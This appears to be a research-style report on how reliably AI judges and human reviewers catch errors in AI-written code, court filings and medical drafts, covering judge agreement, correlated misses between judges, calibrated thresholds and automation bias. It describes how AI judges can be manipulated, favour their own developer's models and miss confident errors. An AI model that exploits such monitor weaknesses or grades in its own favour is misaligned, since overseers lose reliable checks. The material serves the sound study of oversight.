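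OpenAI's original judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro-F1, which averages its performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so a judge that marked everything as met would agree with 77 percent of their grades but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

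*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals compared unlabeled pieces of work by people and models and picked the better one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an AI judge based on GPT-5. The judge agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the formula gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A judge that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent.

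Newer judges do better, especially on precise questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria for research reports and the work logs of coding agents. Two groups of people labeled every item, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria.

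| Output | Best AI judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Coding agents' logs | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The logs were about seven times as long as the reports, which probably made them harder to judge. Peng and colleagues had also removed criteria that were subjective or impossible to check, so a company that writes its rubric quickly should expect lower scores than these.

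Some of the remaining errors are simple confusions. In one example, a coding assistant has a hidden instruction to keep passwords secret and never to mention the instruction itself. The assistant refuses to paste a secret key but cites the instruction as its reason. The judge has to decide whether the assistant kept the instruction hidden, and wrongly answers yes because the assistant refused to reveal the key.

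The latest figures for medical answers come from Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians graded each answer, and a group that included physicians resolved their disagreements. On a scale of agreement like HealthBench's, nine AI judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the final verdicts, while the two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other.

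Two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of verdicts, but that figure includes the errors of both, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they made mistakes equally often and independently, each would have been right about 86 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76), which makes the best AI judges roughly as good as one physician, rather than better. The top score came from Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and the lowest from GPT-6.1-Sol, so a company can't assume that the most capable model will be the best judge.

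Judges can also be consistently too lenient or too strict. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the AI judge scored answers an average of 6.4 points higher than human graders did. For all 11 models compared in *ClinConsensus* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.1 marked fewer medical criteria as met than a judge that the researchers had adjusted to match physicians.

### Why agreement is not correctness

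An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain an error that nobody thought to list. In an example from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge gave practically the same score to two answers that were identical except that one recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

Researchers had a model insert one error into each of many medical answers. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, invented studies and missed drug interactions. Doctors and other health workers reviewed a sample, and in 80 percent of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common result was an unchanged score. On HealthBench, the judge's ability to rank the original answer above the altered one measured 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall results were similar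 when either of two other models was the judge.

Rubrics often caught errors that the physicians who wrote them had anticipated, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They were much worse at catching wrong doses, because a physician can't list every wrong number that an answer might contain.

Criteria can also be wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected were in HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. Other criteria were right in one country but wrong in another. The rubric for a conversation about chest pain from Brazil required Brazilian emergency numbers. When the researchers only translated the rubric into Japanese, the judge correctly marked all 54 answers as failing that criterion. After they changed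 the numbers to Japan's 119, it correctly marked 48 of the same answers as meeting it.

A judge can match people's verdicts without recognizing what makes an answer good. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used answers written by either ChatGPT or Reddit users. A rule based only on who had written each answer matched the human label 68.1 percent of the time, and none of the AI judges did significantly better.

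Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Position* that a mistake common in the training data can affect the judge as well as the answer. They argue this without measuring it, and the objection applies less to a judge with a good rubric. In one of Farrow and colleagues' experiments, detailed rubrics narrowed the gap between weak and strong judges by supplying many of the relevant facts.

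### Length, style and confident mistakes

Research that Rao and Callison-Burch cite found that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. The preference for position is the easiest to deal with, because researchers can shuffle the order of the answers.

Rubrics seem to make AI judges less likely to reward length alone. Farrow and colleagues cite a study in which HealthBench scores changed a lot when the researcher reversed the meaning of a sentence, but much less when the researcher added irrelevant text. Relevant extra text can still earn points because it gives an answer more chances to meet a criterion. Farrow and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to get high rubric scores made its answers more complete but less accurate.

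GDPval offers some evidence of favoritism. OpenAI's judge agreed with human experts less often when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Good work is harder to grade because it is harder to distinguish from a professional's, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When the judge assessed other companies' models, its rate of agreement with experts came closer to the rate at which experts agree with one another.

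Confident wrong answers are a more serious problem for anyone relying on the verdict, because a judge can miss most of them. The model-based checker caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. An invented study can also make an answer look better supported. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion that told the judge to look for invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6 percent of the cases but also flagged many real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

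Someone who knows an AI judge will read their work can also tailor it to the judge. *SoK* concludes that no rubric judge is yet robust to manipulation and proposes further safeguards before schools use one to grade law exams.

### When two judges miss the same errors

A natural response to these faults is to add a second judge and require each answer to pass both. Suppose each judge misses 10 percent of errors. Of 1,000 wrong answers, the first judge lets 100 through. If the second catches 90 percent of those, 10 remain, or 1 percent of the original 1,000.

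This calculation assumes that the 100 answers are no harder for the second judge than the rest. But they are the ones that have already fooled a similar model. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two judges' misses, the share of errors that both miss is

0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9.

At *ρ* = 0 the judges are independent and the result is 1 percent. At *ρ* = 1 they miss exactly the same errors, so the second judge adds nothing.

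Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for judges that had to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the items, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, 6 percent of errors would get past both judges in the example, rather than 1 percent, and the second judge would catch only 40 of the 100 wrong answers that the first missed.

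Larger panels have the same problem. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

One study's main panel used five small open models with two different prompts each. The panel had a correlation of 0.21, so its ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The votes of the three stronger models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

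A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and the best one got 90.5 percent right, while the majority vote got 84.3 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

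### Do separate models, tools and evidence help?

Kvochko's advice to use a separate system is sensible, but a different company's model may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found hardly any difference, with an error correlation of 0.40 between Google's models and 0.42 between strong models from different companies. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

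The correlation between the strong judges and the small open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. If a small model missed 34 percent of errors, pairing it with a strong judge that misses 10 percent would leave 4.4 percent undetected. Pairing two strong judges that each miss 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.42, would leave 4.8 percent. The two options are about equally good at catching errors, but the weak judge would reject many more correct answers.

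A majority vote of all 11 judges was right 91.5 percent of the time on a general set of answers, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of answers about safety, the 11-judge vote was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for those three models.

Tools and outside evidence, such as program tests and payment records, add information that the models may not have. For medical answers, the closest equivalent is looking up each claim. Farrow and colleagues tried this with a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally. The checker selected the planted error for checking in 88.7 percent of cases and found no support for it in 87.5 percent of those, so it caught about 78 percent of the errors that the rubric had missed.

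But the checker also found unsupported claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals, but a company that blocked every flagged answer would block more than half of its chatbot's normal output. Searching for evidence reduces the overlap in errors, but in this form it would leave people many answers to review.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

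People can't review everything, so many systems send them only the outputs the judge is least confident about. Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs and 800 are wrong. The judge sends 2,000 to people, including 600 of the wrong ones, and accepts the other 8,000, which include the remaining 200 wrong ones.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
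| Accepted automatically | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

This is much better than random review, since 2,000 outputs chosen at random would contain only about 160 of the errors. If reviewers correct all 600, which is optimistic, the company removes three quarters of the errors by reading a fifth of the outputs.

The 200 remaining errors are in outputs that the judge accepted with confidence. The company can estimate their number by auditing a random 5 percent of the accepted outputs, or 400. The audit should find about 10 errors, although chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Correcting those 10 would still leave about 190, so the audit is mainly useful for measuring the error rate.

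A second AI judge might not find many of the other errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a confidence level without an explanation. They gave three language models the cases in which Jev was most confidently wrong. In 96 percent of their verdicts, the models repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors had been independent. If the same were true of the 200 errors in the example, a second judge would catch about 8.

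Jev's confidence was still useful, because on most of the test sets it was more likely to be wrong when it was less confident. The language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev, so using them only for doubtful cases saves a lot of money. But even with the best possible cutoff, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Routing works better when the doubtful cases go to someone who has information the first judge lacks.

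### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

The company in the example has to decide how confident the judge must be before the company accepts an output. It can't simply trust the confidence level the judge reports. Liu and colleagues cite research in which language models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the right answer 99 percent of the time but contained it only 65 percent of the time.

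Calibration measures the error rate directly instead of relying on the judge's score. The company has experts label a random sample of outputs, then counts the errors above each possible score threshold. Suppose 400 of the labeled outputs are above a certain threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.5 percent, but the true rate could be higher. A standard statistical calculation puts it at no more than about 4.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the company wants a limit of 5 percent, it can use this threshold. For a limit of 3 percent, it needs a stricter threshold or a larger sample. If it tries many thresholds on the same sample, it also has to correct for the greater chance that one of them meets the limit by luck.

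Rao and Callison-Burch cite Trust or Escalate, which uses an expert-labeled sample to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The guarantee holds even if the judge is mediocre, because a worse judge accepts fewer outputs. But it covers the average over all accepted outputs, so the error rate for one type of question can be much higher. Any mistakes in the experts' labels also carry over to the guarantee.

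The guarantee depends on new outputs resembling the sample. Suppose that 90 percent of the 8,000 accepted outputs answer routine questions and 1 percent of those are wrong, while the other 10 percent answer unusual questions and 16 percent of those are wrong. There are then 72 plus 128, or 200, errors. If a new drug comes onto the market and answers to unusual questions grow to 40 percent of the accepted outputs, there will be 48 plus 512, or 560, errors. The error rate rises from 2.5 to 7 percent, although the judge and the threshold are the same.

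AI judges can be much less accurate on some types of input than on others. In Hossain and colleagues' study, GPT, Claude and Grok judged an average of 92 percent of the general items correctly, but only 71 percent of the safety items. Replacing the chatbot being judged with a newer model also changes the judge's inputs, because the newer model makes different mistakes, which may be more convincing.

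In the example, the company would notice the change if it continued the 5 percent audit, which would now find about 28 errors instead of 10. It could then collect new labels and choose a new threshold. When feedback is slow, as with many medical outcomes, the threshold may be out of date for months before anyone knows.

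## Human review of code, legal work and medical work

In software, law and medicine, a person usually has to approve AI-written work before anyone relies on it. A developer accepts a change to a program, a lawyer signs a court filing, and a doctor signs a note or sends a reply to a patient. Reviewers in the three professions have very different ways to check whether the work is right, although the approval step looks the same.

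| | Code | Court filing | Clinical note or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The changed lines, a description and test results | A finished argument with citations | A draft, and usually the patient's record |
| How long a check takes | Minutes or hours, depending on the size of the change | A minute or so to find each case, much longer to read it | Several minutes per draft |
| How to get the facts independently | Run the program | Look up the cases | Ask or examine the patient |
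| Who is answerable | The developer or company that releases it | The lawyer who signs | The clinician who signs |

A developer who doubts a piece of code can run it. A lawyer can quickly find out whether a cited case exists, but has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. A doctor who reviews an AI-written summary of a consultation may have only memory to compare it with, unless someone recorded the consultation.

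### How much AI-written code do people review?

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report. The developers estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42 percent of the code they committed (saved to a project's history). Ninety-six percent did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before committing it.

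Some of the other 52 percent may check most of the time, or only when the code is important. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* overstates the survey's finding in its headline, which says that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. The article also reports that 61 percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. In the same survey, 38 percent said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's. Sonar benefits from such results, and its report adds that users of its own product are 44 percent less likely to have outages caused by AI code.

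In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined public records of 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They found that 61 percent of the changes had no recorded review. In projects that had both agent and human changes, however, 29 percent of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of the human-written ones.

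Many of the reviewers were AI systems too. The figures imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. Instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, made up 26 percent of the human comments on the agents' changes but less than 2 percent of those on human-written changes. The remaining comments include many real criticisms, but also remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

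Human review of agent-written code has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at changes that projects had accepted. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the usual rate for human-written changes. These figures differ a lot from those of Duma and colleagues because the two studies used different sets of changes and counted reviews differently. Comparisons within each study are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

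It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

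### Do reviewers become less careful?

Someone who has approved a hundred good changes from the same agent may read the next one less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest tenth of the reviews and the latest tenth. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

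Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers did not measure the code's quality. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers' behavior changed, but weaker evidence that they became careless.

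This finding does not necessarily conflict with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found. People could be reviewing more of the agents' changes, but less closely.

People seem to spend more effort on AI code at first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. The amount of reworking probably depends on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 accepted agent-written changes with the same number of human-written ones. On average, changes from the agent Devin took more commits than human-written ones, while those from OpenAI's Codex took fewer.

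More time does not guarantee a better check. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent more time looking at the labeled parts, up to 60 percent more for complex code. However, their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they did not read in finer detail. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

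Careful review can still catch things that tests miss, as METR's maintainers did when they turned down patches that had passed every test.

### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

METR also ran the best-known trial of how AI affects developers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

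In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute calls checking AI output a "verification tax". He attributes the slowdown largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Screen recordings from the trial make this plausible. When developers could use AI, they spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4 percent waiting for it. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup and 5 of waiting. Developers also accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they discarded much of the code they reviewed.

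The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a method suited to small samples and found an interval from just below zero to about 42 percent.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include zero.

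The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and those were likely the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that recent models speed developers up, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much.

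Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but less reliable. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They knew about the first trial, in which developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

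A developer can save time overall and still spend a larger share of their working time on checking. Neither trial was designed to count the errors developers missed, so the faster developers may not have checked enough.

### How an invented citation reaches a judge

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm later gave the court a three-page list of around three dozen errors. Some were passages that do not seem to exist in the real cases the motion cited. Others were clerical errors that the firm said were unrelated to AI. The motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

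Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy on AI use and a second level of review. By the firm's own account, its lawyers ignored the policy and the second review missed the errors (Hoodline, 2026). Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Sullivan & Cromwell then rechecked everything it had filed in the case and found no other errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

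An invented citation can get through each stage of this process for a different reason. When a lawyer drafts a motion with AI, the model supplies a case name, court, year and page number in the usual format, so nothing looks wrong. A lawyer preparing an emergency motion also has little time to open every case.

A more senior lawyer then reads the draft, mainly to see whether the argument works. An invented case won't seem to weaken the argument, and may even appear to support it unusually well, because the model generated the case to fit the sentence that cites it. The senior lawyer may also assume that whoever wrote the draft looked up the cases. When the firm files the motion, the court's electronic system accepts it without checking the citations.

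The opposing lawyers are often the first people with a strong reason to look up every case, since finding an invented one helps their client. The judge and the judge's staff may also check, but all of this happens after the firm has put its name to the document.

A lawyer could have caught an invented case at any of these stages by looking up the citation in a case database.

Frey reports that a federal judge in Texas now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text with traditional legal research. The certificate makes clear who is responsible, but it helps only if the lawyer does the research before signing. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers were already responsible for their filings, and their firm already had a policy.

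### Why a count of bad filings is not an error rate

News reports and court decisions make it possible to count the filings in which someone discovered an invented citation. A growing count shows that the problem persists, but not what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations.

Suppose lawyers in one city file 1,000 AI-assisted motions, and 50 of them cite an invented case. Opposing lawyers check the citations in one motion out of five, so they find about 10 of the 50. In another city, 20 of 1,000 AI-assisted motions cite an invented case, but opposing lawyers check the citations in every motion and find all 20. The second city has twice as many known errors, even though its error rate is less than half the first city's.

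The count can therefore rise because more lawyers use AI, the tools make more errors, or more people look for those errors. It also covers only documents that somebody had a reason to challenge. A contract or a letter of advice may contain the same kind of error, but no opposing lawyer reads it when it is new, and the error may never surface or may surface years later in a dispute.

Researchers could estimate the rate by looking up every citation in a random sample of court filings. This is feasible because most filings are public, although they don't usually show whether the lawyer used AI. One filing can contain dozens of errors, as in the Sullivan & Cromwell case, so the share of bad filings could differ greatly from the share of bad citations.

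### When doctors see wrong advice

Medical researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong advice to measure directly how often reviewers miss errors. Many of these experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

According to the review, the clearest experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

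| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave a mammogram the wrong rating more than half of the time when the AI's suggested rating was wrong. They had the image in front of them and could have rated it without the suggestion. Being able to examine the evidence independently is therefore not enough to protect a reviewer from the AI's errors.

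The table exaggerates the harm from wrong advice because it compares wrong advice with right advice, which probably improved some of the ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that instead compared wrong advice with no advice. Accuracy was still significantly lower with wrong advice. The article also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

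Language models present a similar risk. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomized trial of physicians who use ChatGPT for diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, which about 70 percent did. One group got advice without errors, and the other got advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since all participants had the training, the trial can't show whether training helps, but it does show that 20 hours of it was not enough to keep flawed advice from lowering their scores.

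Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and others with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access to it must have missed many good answers, either because they did not ask for them or because they did not believe them. Making doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore increase false rejects as well as reduce false accepts.

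Whether AI advice helps a doctor depends partly on the doctor's own knowledge. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared. The doctors who benefit most from the advice are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

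### Errors in drafted notes and messages

Many doctors now use AI for writing more than for diagnosis. The AI drafts a reply to a patient's message or a note about a consultation, and the doctor edits and approves it.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed the problems in two thirds of the flawed drafts. That figure is approximate, because epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies that only about 20 doctors took part. If 10 percent of drafts contained an error and doctors corrected a third of those, nearly 7 percent of the replies they sent would still be wrong.

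Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of systems that listen to a consultation and write the note, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those notes had so many errors to begin with that the reviewers can hardly have expected them to be right.

*For the record* also reports that omissions are especially hard to notice. If a patient mentions an allergy at the end of a consultation and the note leaves it out, every sentence in the note is still true. The doctor has to remember the allergy to notice that it is missing, and may be reading the note hours later, after seeing many other patients.

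In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes. Writing them from scratch could take more or less time, depending on the doctor and the patient.

AI drafts save clinicians little time on replies to patients. In a New York University study covered in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, almost every draft needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more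 than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts could sometimes add editing work.

Opening the patient's record to confirm a dose or a test result could take a doctor longer than the 20 seconds saved. A doctor who uses the drafts to save time therefore has a reason to skip the check that would catch a factual error.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Human review may not work better as AI improves and makes fewer errors, because a reviewer who seldom sees an error has less reason to look for one.

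A doctor who spends 4.5 minutes on each draft note will come across a serious error every 45 minutes on average if one note in 10 contains one, and every 15 hours of review if one in 200 does. At the lower rate, a doctor who catches only a third of the errors would notice one every 45 hours, and could reasonably conclude from experience that the drafts are almost always right. The doctor seldom hears about the errors that got through, so nothing corrects this impression.

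Paying less attention to a more reliable tool is partly sensible. If errors fall from 10 percent of notes to 0.5 percent, and the doctor relaxes and catches a third of them instead of two thirds, the share of notes with an undetected error still falls by nine tenths, from about 3.3 to 0.33 percent. Patients are better off, but the improvement comes entirely from the tool. The doctor's approval adds much less protection than before, which matters most where a single undetected error can kill someone.

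Most experiments can't show how people handle rare errors, because researchers need enough errors to measure. In the mammogram experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists plenty of chances to become suspicious. Reviewers in a hospital with a more accurate tool might therefore miss an even larger share of its errors. But people may take more care with real patients than with fictional cases.

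### Helping reviewers catch more errors

**Highlighting doubtful answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. They evaluated six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious, deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. The rating averaged estimates from three models of different families.

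The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the advice. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The system has to run three more models for every case, but a misleading green light is probably the bigger drawback. The three models may all make the same mistake and approve a wrong answer, and a doctor who sees a green light may look less closely than one who sees no light. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors, which may be easier for other models to detect than the errors a model makes on its own.

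A system can help reviewers by showing them the cited case, the test result or the part of the conversation that supports each statement. Huang and colleagues' specialists became much more accurate at checking research reports when they had both evidence and verdicts from AI checkers. The experience of the radiologists, who had the evidence from the start, shows that reviewers also need time to use it and the habit of doing so. For a legal citation, adding a link to the case takes almost no effort and saves the reviewer from having to search for it.

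A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and then compare the two. Any disagreement is a reason to look again, and the doctor can't adopt the AI's suggestion without noticing, but may still switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This method also saves no time, because the doctor does the whole job before getting any help. In the 2024 trial, physicians without the language model spent an average of 565 seconds on each case. The method makes little sense for notes, motions or code, because the reviewer would have to write the whole document before seeing the AI's version.

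Yu and colleagues suggest that software teams rotate reviewers, take a second look when someone approves a long run of changes, and show reviewers how their approval rate compares with the defects found later. These measures would be inexpensive, but the researchers did not test them. Rotation could do harm if it replaced a reviewer who knows the code well with one who doesn't.

The experiments on doctors measured how many planted errors the doctors missed, and a hospital could do the same in everyday work. If 0.5 percent of real drafts contain a serious error and the hospital plants errors in another 2 percent, reviewers would encounter errors five times as often. They would have more reason to stay alert, and the hospital would learn what share of errors they catch, which it can't learn from approvals alone.

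The hospital would need a reliable way to stop any planted error that a doctor approved, since otherwise a patient could receive dangerous advice that the hospital had written deliberately. Reviewers would also spend time on drafts that help nobody directly. Useful measurements would take a while to collect. If a doctor catches 7 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 35 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 59 percent. If 2 percent of drafts contained planted errors, the doctor would have to review about 1,000 drafts to produce those 20 results.

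## Measuring whether checking keeps pace with deployment

A hospital that plants errors in AI drafts can learn what share of them its own doctors catch. To find out whether checking keeps pace with AI use across a whole sector, such as software or medicine, researchers would need four numbers:

- the volume of AI outputs that people use
- the share of those outputs that go through a check
- the share of errors that the check catches
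- the harm from the errors that remain

They would also need the error rate before checking, but any study that measures how many errors a check catches has to count the errors anyway.

### Two invented sectors

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that people correct every error they find and that checked and unchecked outputs are equally likely to be wrong.

| | Software changes | Replies to patients |
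|---|---|---|
| Outputs used per month | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before checking | 10% | 10% |
| Share checked | 60% | 100% |
| Errors caught in checked outputs | 90% | 30% |
| Errors that remain | 4,600 (4.6%) | 700 (7.0%) |
| Average harm per remaining error | $50 | $1,000 |
| Total harm | $230,000 | $700,000 |

If *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the error rate, *c* the share checked and *s* the share of errors caught, then

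remaining errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *s*).

The replies have a higher residual error rate than the changes, even though the doctors check every reply and the developers leave 40 percent of the changes unchecked. A survey of only how often people check would therefore rank the two sectors in the wrong order.

The developers would do better still if they chose the riskiest changes to check. If the 60 percent they checked contained 80 percent of the errors, 2,800 errors would remain instead of 4,600.

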